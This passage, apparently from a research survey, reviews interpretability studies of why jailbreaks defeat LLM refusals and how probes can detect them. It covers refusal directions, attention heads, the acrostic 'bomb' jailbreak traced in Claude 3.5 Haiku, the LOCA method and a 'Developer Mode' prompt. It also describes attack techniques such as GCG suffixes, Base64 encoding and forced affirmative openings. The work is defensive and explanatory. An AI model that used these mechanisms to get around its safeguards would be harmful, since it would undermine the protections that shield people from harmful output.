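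For each type of jailbreak j, the researchers compared the same requests with and without the jailbreak:

v_j = mean(h with jailbreak j − h without it)

Ball and colleagues took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction and averaged over 282 pairs. The resulting jailbreak vector is the average shift that the jailbreak causes. Vectors from very different jailbreaks pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. As controls, they made one vector from translating requests into Italian, which seldom works as a jailbreak, and another from happy and sad statements. Both control vectors were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other.

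The researchers then tested whether a vector from one type of jailbreak could stop the others. They took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations while the model answered. On average, less than 5% of the prompts still succeeded in the four main models. One of the vectors came from GCG, an algorithm that searches for adversarial suffixes. Subtracting that vector stopped every jailbreak tested on both Vicuna models and on Qwen, including role-play prompts that share almost no wording with a GCG suffix. This result would have been hard to predict from the text of the prompts without examining the activations.

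Random vectors of the same length also stopped some jailbreaks, leaving 57–71% successful. They often did so by garbling the answer, whereas jailbreak vectors usually produced a direct refusal.

### The fall in represented harmfulness

To find out what the jailbreak vectors have in common, Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector for each model. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This comparison is more controlled than the one between safety benchmarks and Alpaca, because topic and phrasing change much less.

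In Vicuna 13B, the cosine similarity between a plain harmful request and this vector rose steeply towards the end of the instruction. The similarity at that point was lower for every type of jailbreak plotted. The other models showed a similar pattern, though jailbreaks lowered the similarity much less in MPT 7B.

The size of the fall poorly predicted how often a jailbreak worked. The two largest falls came from jailbreaks that hide the request among unrelated writing tasks, and one of these, which asks for poems, succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A jailbreak that tells the model to play an evil confidant produced a fairly small fall in Qwen but succeeded about 96% of the time.

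Ball and colleagues measured the fall only in jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. If failed prompts of the same type show an equal fall, it may be a side effect of the jailbreak's wording and have little to do with its success.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether reduced harmfulness explains why the vectors transfer between jailbreaks. They removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the steering experiment with the remainder. The table gives the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

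| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The last two rows are based on only 37 and 50 prompts. The table omits Llama 3 8B because its reported average without the harmfulness component, 35.4%, is the same as the number for Llama 3.2 3B. The results for Llama 3 8B's individual vectors, however, average 18.8%.

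In every model except MPT, the vectors lost much of their effect without the harmfulness component. The remainder still did better than a random vector, keeping about a quarter of the full vector's advantage in Llama 2 13B, about half in Qwen and nearly all in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that reduced harmfulness is the main mechanism the jailbreaks share in almost all the models, but not the only one. They add that a single vector may not capture everything a model represents about harm, so some of the remainder could be harmfulness too.

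### Attention heads for refusing and complying

These measurements concern the residual stream as a whole. He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, looked for the components responsible, using seven attacks on two Llama-2 models, Llama-3-8B and two Vicuna models. They first trained probes to separate harmful requests from safe ones. They then applied the logit lens to a probe's direction to find one token that stands for refusal, such as "Sorry", and one that stands for compliance, such as "Sure". Each component received a score:

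refusal score = contribution to the logit of "Sorry" − contribution to the logit of "Sure"

Only a few attention heads had large scores. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 pushed hardest towards refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 pushed hardest towards compliance on safe ones. He et al. call them the refusal and affirmation signal heads. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B.

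The table shows how each attack affected the two heads in Llama-2-7B. Each head's output is scaled so that 1 is its normal level, measured on safe requests for the affirmation head and on harmful requests for the refusal head.

| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request, no jailbreak | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception: stories within stories | 1.00 | 0.10 |
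| ReNeLLM: request placed inside another task | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon: encrypted request in a coding problem | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz: automatically varied jailbreak templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN: role-play prompts refined by an evolutionary search | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GCG: optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR: request rewritten by another language model | 0.98 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues state that all the attacks suppress the refusal signal and enhance the affirmation signal. Their results support the claim about affirmation better than the claim about refusal. The affirmation head's output rose above its level on plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of attack and model, though sometimes only slightly. The refusal head's output stayed above 0.85 in 13 of the 35. The same attack could also affect models very differently. ReNeLLM reduced the refusal head's output to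 0.04 in Llama-2-13B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B.

In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer, but classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers. He et al. report that some successful attacks produce activations close to those of harmful requests.

Across prompts, the probes' "safe" scores correlated with the combined shift in the two heads (coefficients of 0.64 to 0.79). This is weaker evidence than it seems because the two measures are not independent. The tokens used to score the heads came from the safety direction, and the heads write into the residual stream that the probes read. Some correlation would be likely even if neither measure explained why the jailbreak worked.

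Some jailbroken replies begin with a refusal and then answer anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active while the model wrote its opening refusal, then became less active as the model began to help. A measurement at the end of the prompt would have missed this change.

### The harmfulness-suppression account

Overall, this work suggests that jailbreaks cause a model to represent a harmful request as harmless. A chat model represents how harmful a request is and carries this signal to the position where the reply begins. When the signal is strong, the model refuses. A jailbreak weakens the signal, perhaps by drawing attention away from the harmful words or surrounding them with innocent ones, and the model then answers as it would any other request.

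If this is right, a jailbroken request should score lower for harmfulness than the same request in plain form, which is what Ball and colleagues found in most cases. Successful attempts should also score lower than failed ones, but whether they do is still an open question. Jailbreaks that lower the score more should tend to work more often, though the comparison between types of jailbreak is evidence against this. Restoring the lost harmfulness signal should also restore refusal.

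The steering experiments that appear to confirm that last prediction would probably give the same result even if the account were wrong. Adding the refusal direction made Gemma refuse even the harmless yoga question, so we can expect it to stop many jailbreaks, however they work.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection onto the refusal direction exceeds the pull towards compliance. For the plain lock question, the projection is 7 and the pull is 4, so the model refuses. One jailbreak lowers the projection to 2. Another leaves it at 7 but raises the pull to 9, for example by insisting that the reply begin with "Sure". Both jailbreaks succeed, although only the first makes the request look harmless. Adding 5 to the projection restores refusal in both cases, since 7 exceeds 4 and 12 exceeds 9. In Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR resemble the second jailbreak, because the refusal head remains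 fully active while the affirmation head's activity rises almost to its normal level for safe requests.

The same problem affects the experiment that removed harmfulness from the jailbreak vectors. Ball and colleagues validated their harmfulness vector by showing that it causes refusals when added to harmless questions. Most jailbreak vectors point partly away from it, so subtracting one pushes the model towards refusal. Removing the harmfulness component weakens that push, which would reduce the number of restored refusals even if the jailbreaks had succeeded for some other reason.

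In the more informative reverse experiment, Ball and colleagues added jailbreak vectors while the four main models responded to plain harmful requests. The models complied with 27–93% of these requests, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0–19% for random vectors. The average shift caused by a jailbreak can therefore produce compliance without the jailbreak's text. However, that shift includes everything the jailbreak changed, of which harmfulness is only one part. Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points, so steering with them affects more than refusal.

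For a more direct test, a researcher could take one successful jailbreak, measure how much the harmfulness component dropped at each token, and restore exactly that amount at those tokens. If the model then refused, the drop was probably necessary for that jailbreak to work. If it still complied, the jailbreak must have been able to prevent refusal in another way. The result might well differ between a role-play prompt and an optimised suffix.

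Even then, the researcher would need to know whether the component represents harm or the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, but the suffix they tested strongly suppressed the refusal direction. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

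## Why different jailbreaks succeed for different reasons

A jailbreak could make a request look harmless, keep the model from identifying what the user wants, stop the model from refusing a request it represents as harmful, or strengthen its tendency to answer. If different jailbreaks work in different ways, developers have more than one weakness to fix. Several lines of evidence suggest that they do, though some experiments support this better than others.

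### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the usual refusal direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, perhaps because they contain a word such as "kill". They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

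The researchers looked at two positions, the last token of the request and the last post-instruction token. At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and those of answered harmless requests. They then scored the exceptions by which average they resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly scored above zero and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored below zero, so activations there grouped by harmfulness rather than by whether the model refused. At the last post-instruction token the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by refusal. In Llama-2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

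Dropping the post-instruction tokens from the prompt also lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Much of the refusal signal may therefore form after the request ends. But a prompt without its usual template is unfamiliar to the model, and that alone might weaken refusal.

For a causal test, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the last post-instruction token. In Llama-2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse, so ordinary steering wasn't enough to distinguish their effects. The researchers therefore added a question to each prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.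 Representing a request as harmful should produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No".

Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Adding the harmfulness direction can't simply make refusal phrases more likely, because it produces a refusal in one task and an affirmative reply in the other. The evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm is weaker, because adding it might slightly raise the harm the model represents while pushing the answer towards "No" much more strongly.

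Zhao and colleagues then scored prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. The table gives the percentage of these prompts whose harm score, averaged over all layers at the end of the request, stayed above zero.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

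By this measure, the models still represented the request as harmful with nearly all the successful suffixes, but they answered anyway. Zhao and colleagues conclude that persuasion, by contrast, can make a model represent a harmful request as harmless. This happened with most of the persuasion prompts in Llama-2 but only a minority in the other two models. In Qwen2, templates had this effect more often than persuasion did. How a jailbreak works seems to depend on the model as well as the type of attack.

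These results are compatible with the fall in represented harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured, since a score can fall by half and still be positive. But zero is a convenient cut-off, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right one may be different. When a request scores just above zero, its represented harmfulness may be too low to affect the later layers.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, after which the models began to answer harmful requests they hadn't seen before. The harm score barely changed, as one would expect if harm and refusal are represented separately, but the refusal representation barely changed either. Something that neither score captures must therefore have changed the models' behaviour, and a jailbreak might exploit the same thing.

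### More than one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to stop most refusals, which doesn't mean that only one direction can do it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They used gradient descent to find a direction r that minimises

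L = λ₁L_remove + λ₂L_add + λ₃L_retain

The first two terms are small when r passes Arditi and colleagues' removal and addition tests. The third is small when removing r leaves the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged. The λs set the weight of each term.

They then searched for regions of such directions. Each region is a cone, the set of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where the b's are fixed vectors at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, which includes (0.6, 0.8). They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In cones with more dimensions, more of the directions they sampled worked badly, especially in small models.

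A cone could still reflect a single mechanism. The researchers observed that removing one direction in an early layer can weaken another in later layers, even if the two are at right angles. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They penalised violations during the search and found several directions that came close to this standard. Removing any of them still jailbroke the models far more often than removing a random direction. Removing several at once worked better than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more worked better than removing the usual refusal direction.

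A jailbreak might therefore suppress one of these directions and leave the usual one almost intact. A researcher who tracked only the usual one would then see no cause. To check that text can have this effect, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes both to produce compliance and to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes greatly reduced that direction and succeeded 36% of the time. However, they were built to suppress the direction, and everyday jailbreaks may not do so. The researchers also trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated by steering with the usual refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

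### Predicting whether an unfamiliar attack will work

If jailbreaks share a cause, a probe trained to predict whether some attacks succeed should also work on others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The paper reports 10,800 attempts, which probably include the unmodified requests, since 35 × 300 is 10,500. An automated grader judged whether each reply was harmful. The median attack succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model, while the best attack on Ministral 8B succeeded more than 90% of the time.

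The probes predicted whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed from the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. The researchers balanced the data so that half the attempts were successes. On new prompts made with familiar attacks, accuracy exceeded 80% for two Llama models and Ministral, and was at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Except on Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning, average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

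Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Another explanation is that the probes learned to identify the attack and predict its usual outcome, which could work well because success rates vary so much between attacks. Balancing the dataset as a whole doesn't prevent this. Such a probe would fail on a new attack even if every attack worked in the same way. Comparing the probes with a predictor given only the attack's name would show how much of their accuracy on familiar attacks comes from this shortcut, but the study compares them with random guessing.

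The steering results suggest that different attacks have something in common. The researchers used the probes to push activations towards predicted jailbreak success or failure while the models answered 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Pushing towards success could make the models comply more, and pushing towards failure made them comply less. Probes with a small neural network inside had a larger effect than linear ones. Since the probes affected requests without a jailbreak, they probably learned something general about refusal as well as cues specific to each attack. Kirch and colleagues accept that a universal feature may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

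### A harmful request that the model assembles too late

A jailbreak may also work at an earlier stage than harm recognition or refusal, by keeping the model from representing the request at all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces a jailbreak of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the initials of an innocent phrase, asks how to make one and tells the model to answer immediately. The model writes the word, gives one sentence of rough instructions, then starts a new sentence with "However" and refuses. It refuses from the start when asked openly.

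The researchers built attribution graphs for both prompts. With the open question, features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for harmful requests, which promote the "I" that opens a refusal. With the jailbreak, separate groups of features each promote some of the letters of the hidden word. Their effects combine only in the output, so no feature for the whole word is active beforehand to trigger a refusal. The model also has roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the end of the word, which is consistent with it assembling the letters separately.

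This explains the first word of the reply but not the second, since "bomb" is already in the text by then. On that token, the two most plausible features for harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their level for the open question. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature on that token that represents making a bomb, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most. The successful intervention used ten times the activation that the feature reaches later in the reply, so it is stronger evidence that the connection can trigger a refusal than that a missing connection normally prevents one.

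Two or three words later, the reply mentions making a bomb, and the relevant features rise to about 80% of their level when the question is asked openly. The chance of an immediate refusal is still only about 5%, because the model has started a sentence, and grammar and consistency favour finishing it. At the full stop, features for a new sentence combine with those for harmful requests to make "However" a more likely next word.

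If the model needs to start a new sentence to refuse, preventing it from ending the first one should delay the refusal. Asking it to write without punctuation did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. Anyone with access to the chatbot could run this test, but the idea for it came from the graph.

When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, the model refused directly, without the "However", but when they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. The features therefore seem to allow refusal mainly by changing where the model attends, an effect that attribution graphs leave out. The graphs also trace only active features, so they can't explain why the refusal features stayed inactive after the first word.

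The explanation may not extend far beyond this prompt. Replacing one word of the innocent phrase with another that starts with the same letter made the model likely to refuse as soon as it had mentioned making a bomb.

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a failed version of the jailbreak that spells out "bomb" with spaces between the letters. The researchers had expected the model to refuse it for the same reason it refuses the open question. But the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb, which suggested that the verb hardly mattered. When they changed "make" to "detect", the model still refused as though the user had asked how to create explosives. It answered the "detect" question when they wrote "bomb" normally or hid it in initials, so the spaced letters themselves seem to provoke the refusal.

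The graph led Anthropic's researchers to the question, and they answered it with a few edits to the prompt. They believe they would have missed the effect without the graph. An automated search that swapped one word at a time might well have found it too, but nobody ran one. The graph didn't show why spaced letters matter, because much of the path led back to error nodes, which represent the parts of the computation that the replacement model doesn't reproduce. The researchers present these results as preliminary.

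### Continuing against refusing

Language models first learn to continue text and only later learn to refuse, so a jailbreak can also work by strengthening the tendency to continue. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such attack on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The attack moves a short phrase inviting a continuation from inside the user's turn to just after it. The prompt then succeeds much more often, and topic or vocabulary can't explain the difference because the wording stays the same.

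The researchers used patching to shortlist attention heads that might be responsible, then switched off the ten highest-scoring heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. In Llama-2, they also multiplied the outputs of up to three heads of either kind by five. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three sets of harmful requests.

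| Requests | Unmodified model | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

The opposite effects fit the idea of a competition, and they are weaker in random heads. When the researchers steered Llama-2 with both kinds of selected heads, the attack succeeded on 11% of JailbreakBench requests and 10% of MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 24% and 53% with random heads.

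The test doesn't fully justify the name "continuation head", because any head that helps the model produce an answer could pass it. The researchers would need to study these heads on ordinary text to show that they specialise in continuing. The patching step is also hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues describe moving activations from the jailbreak run into the refused run, but they read the scores as if the patch restored refusal in the jailbreak run. The switching-off and amplification experiments are more reliable because they don't depend on that reading.

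To find out what the safety heads do, the researchers asked the models Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm. The unmodified Llama-2 identified 89% of the AdvBench requests as harmful, but only 52% with its safety heads switched off. In Qwen2.5, the figure stayed at 97% with the heads switched off, while amplifying them fivefold cut it to 45%, presumably by pushing the model to say "No". So heads that have the same effect on the attack seem to help Llama-2 recognise harm and help Qwen2.5 carry out the refusal.

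These results cover two fairly small models and one kind of attack. The replies were also limited to 32 tokens, which might cut off a late refusal like Claude's.

### LOCA, a method for explaining one jailbreak at a time

If the reason depends on the attack, the model and sometimes a single word, an investigator may do better to explain each successful jailbreak separately. Kumar and Ahuja developed LOCA for this purpose. It starts with a plain request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. It then looks for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's activations, all at one layer, that brings the refusal back. It works as follows:

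1. **Match the tokens.** If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 200, LOCA pairs each plain token with 20 jailbreak tokens. The post-instruction tokens pair up one to one.
2. **Score every possible patch.** A patch changes the activation at one token i along one SAE feature v. Its score estimates how much closer the patch would bring the jailbreak's first-token probabilities to those of the plain request.
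3. **Make the best patch.** LOCA sets the amount of that feature at that token to its value in the matching activation from the plain request, and leaves the rest of the activation alone.
4. **Repeat.** The model runs again with the patch in place, and LOCA recalculates every score before choosing the next patch. In the main experiments it makes up to 20.

The score in the second step is

d(i, v) = (g_i · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

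Here g_i is the gradient, at token i, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of first-token probabilities. This divergence is zero when the probabilities match and increases as they differ more. If the gradient along a feature is −0.5 and the patch would raise that feature by 1.5, the predicted change in the divergence is −0.75. LOCA chooses the patch with the most negative score.

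For a feature v of length 1, the patch itself is

h_new = h_jailbreak − (h_jailbreak · v)v + (h_plain · v)v

Suppose the jailbreak's activation is (6, −2), the plain request's is (5, 5) and the feature is (0.6, 0.8). The two activations' projections onto the feature are 2 and 7. Patching changes the jailbreak's activation to (9, 2), which raises its projection to 7 and leaves the part at right angles to the feature unchanged. LOCA thus shifts the activation by a measured difference between two prompts, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector whose strength the researcher chooses.

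### How well LOCA restores refusal

In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed an average of 6 to 8 patches to restore the refusal's first token. From layer 7 onwards, it succeeded in every case. It needed about 9 patches in Gemma 3 27B, 10 in Qwen3-8B and 12 in Gemma 2 2B, generally in later layers. Two earlier methods for finding features that affect refusal often failed even after 20 patches.

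Both of those methods were designed for other uses, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them. Both average gradients over all the tokens and rank the features only once. To test whether this explains the gap, the researchers tried two reduced versions of LOCA on Gemma 2. Both versions ranked the patches only once, but one averaged the gradients and the other kept a separate gradient for each token. The full method beat both, so the repeated scoring helps, probably because each patch alters the effects of the others.

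The estimates behind the scores are also reasonably accurate. Predicted and actual changes in the divergence had a correlation of 0.81 across 28,000 patches in Llama. The largest errors were at layer 3, the earliest layer tested.

LOCA selects different tokens at different depths. In Llama's early layers it mostly patches tokens in the request itself, and in the middle layers it shifts towards punctuation and post-instruction tokens. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal appears after the end of the request.

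The weakest part of the evaluation is the definition of refusal. LOCA aims to reproduce the first token of the model's reply to the plain request, and the main measure of success is whether that token matches. In 10% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs, the refusal and the jailbroken answer already began with the same word, so LOCA had little to change. Most of these pairs came from a few types of jailbreak, including some that get the model to refuse first and then answer. Kumar and Ahuja also used an automated grader to judge complete replies for 50 Llama cases. LOCA again beat the other methods, but those replies were produced after all 20 patches. The average of six to eight patches is therefore the number needed to change the first token, and changing the complete reply might take more.

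Pairing the request's tokens at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a harmful request may carry similar safety-related information. If so, LOCA can restore refusal by patching in that information from almost any token of the plain request, and knowing exactly which token it patches may do little to explain how the jailbreak removed the information.

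### The "Developer Mode" case

Kumar and Ahuja examined one explanation closely. The prompt tells Llama that it is operating in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. At layer 11, LOCA restored the first token of a refusal with two patches:

| Token | Change | What usually activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| "assistant", in the marker that opens the model's turn | Increased by 1.50 | Harmful requests, such as those about violence or crime |
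| A closing punctuation mark in the prompt | Decreased by 1.48 | Requests to write code |

They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. The first claim fits the harmfulness-suppression account, and the second adds an explanation specific to this prompt. Both claims depend on the feature labels being accurate. A feature that activates after requests for code might respond to technical instructions in general, or to a format that such requests often share.

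At layer 3, the same jailbreak took five patches, which are much harder to interpret. The first reduces a feature with no clear pattern, at an instruction telling the model to make up answers it doesn't know. Others reduce features that respond to text about website logins and newsletters, or about chemical companies. The fifth patch brings back the refusal, yet it increases a feature that activates on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted this feature. The patch may be causally important, but without a reliable label for the feature, it doesn't help explain the jailbreak.

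A small set of patches can restore refusal without explaining why the jailbreak worked. The prompt is about 670 tokens long and the feature numbers in the Llama SAE go above 125,000, so LOCA had about 80 million patches to choose from. A few of them might restore refusal through a mechanism that the jailbreak didn't affect. Running LOCA with random directions in place of SAE features would show how easily this happens, but Kumar and Ahuja don't report such a control. LOCA also chooses the patch that looks best at each step, so it may miss a smaller set of patches that work only in combination.

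The first-token measure is also particularly risky here. In one of the failures Kumar and Ahuja describe, the model responds to another "Developer Mode" prompt by refusing and then giving a second, compliant answer. Changing the first token to "I" may not stop such a prompt.

### What deleting sentences would have shown

Kumar and Ahuja compare LOCA only with other white-box methods. An obvious black-box alternative is to delete one sentence of the jailbreak at a time and see whether the model refuses. With a 30-sentence prompt and 20 replies to each version, this takes 600 replies. If the investigator can see token probabilities and relies on the first token, as LOCA does, it takes only 30 runs of the model. LOCA needs about seven seconds for 20 patches, so neither method takes much compute.

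In the "Developer Mode" case, deleting parts of the prompt would have shown which ones the jailbreak needed. LOCA's first patch at layer 3 points to the instruction to make up answers. If the model still complied without that instruction, the jailbreak didn't need it, regardless of how the patch changes the activations. If the model refused in most samples, the instruction probably mattered.

Deletion also has problems. If two sentences have the same effect, removing only one changes nothing, so finding them requires deleting sentences in pairs, and a 30-sentence prompt has 435 pairs. Deleting a sentence also alters the prompt's length and flow, which may itself affect the response. The method is little use against an optimised suffix, which has no sentences and may stop working when almost any part of it changes. Even when deletion finds the crucial sentence, it doesn't explain why that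 sentence works, whereas LOCA at least provides a possible reason.

The two methods would work better together. LOCA suggests that the "Developer Mode" prompt succeeds partly because it resembles a request for code. An investigator could test this by giving the model an equally privileged role unrelated to software. If the explanation is right, the code feature should become less active and the model should refuse more often. If the model complies just as often, the resemblance to code probably didn't matter.

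Case-level explanations need tests like this more than global ones do. A global explanation, such as the claim that jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, applies to thousands of prompts, so researchers can check it against jailbreaks that weren't used to form it. An explanation tailored to one prompt was formed from the only case it covers, and altered versions of that prompt are the closest thing to new data. Researchers could also run LOCA on many jailbreaks and compare the results. If the code feature appeared often in "Developer Mode" prompts but rarely in persuasive ones, they would have an explanation for a family of attacks, which they could test on prompts from that family that they hadn't yet run through LOCA.

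## Jailbreak detection and defence from activations and from text alone

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt developed the best-known explanation of jailbreaks, in *Jailbroken* (2023), using only a chat interface. It is a useful baseline for explanations based on internal states. Developers also need to stop jailbreaks, whatever causes them, and for this task probes that read a model's activations compete directly with classifiers that read only the text.

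### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues argue that some jailbreaks exploit "competing objectives" by setting the first two against the third. For example, a user may tell the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". The instruction is harmless in itself, but once the model has written those words, it is unlikely to continue with a refusal.

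Their other proposal, mismatched generalisation, is that models pick up abilities in pretraining that safety training never covers. For example, a large model may be able to read a request in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters, digits and symbols, without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 32 harmful prompts. GPT-4 answered 22% of them when told to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, but only 6% when told to begin with "Hello!". It answered 25% when the prompt banned apologies and words common in refusals, and none when the prompt reversed those rules, so the content of the instructions mattered. But 22% is only seven prompts and 6% is two, and Claude v1.3 answered none with either opening. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo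 answered 3%, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding.

If this account is right, new abilities will bring new jailbreaks, a filter will miss anything the model can decode but the filter can't, and training against one family of attacks will leave the model vulnerable to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, but at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 prompts. Developers have since replaced these models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones.

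One weakness of the account is that almost any successful jailbreak fits one of its two categories after the fact. It also doesn't identify the stage at which refusal fails. An encoded request might succeed because the model never represents it as harmful, or because the model does but answers anyway. Internal measurements can distinguish these cases. He and colleagues' probes classified encrypted requests to Llama-2-7B as safe at every layer, which suggests that the model didn't represent the harm. Zhao and colleagues' results for optimised suffixes suggest that the model represented the harm but answered anyway. The continuation and safety heads that Deng and colleagues found are a possible mechanism for competing objectives.

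Internal accounts have been less useful for predicting which new prompts will work. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on types of attack that weren't in their training data. Wei and colleagues, however, used their two principles to design attacks, and the best combination succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-part account a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of jailbreaks are insufficiently understood.

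### Accuracy and cost of probes

The usual text-based detector is a second language model, which developers prompt to judge a conversation or fine-tune as a classifier. It must process the whole conversation again. A probe uses activations that the protected model has already computed, so it adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A linear probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

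A probe can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than a language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a task related to jailbreak detection, recognising conversations that could lead to significant harm, including innocent ones such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, after removing examples that a word-count classifier could identify from a few revealing words, and then tested the probes on six outside datasets.

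The best probes, which used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a millionth of the compute. The largest prompted models did better. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, a far higher share than most services would see. If only 100 of a service's 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, then at these rates the probe would catch 43 of them and the language model 55, but each would also flag 999 low-stakes conversations. Neither is accurate enough to block users by itself. The probe is better suited to choosing which conversations should get a more resource-intensive check.

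McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted model. The prompted model received no examples, so the probes' advantage may come as much from the target data as from the activations.

### Long prompts and unfamiliar attacks

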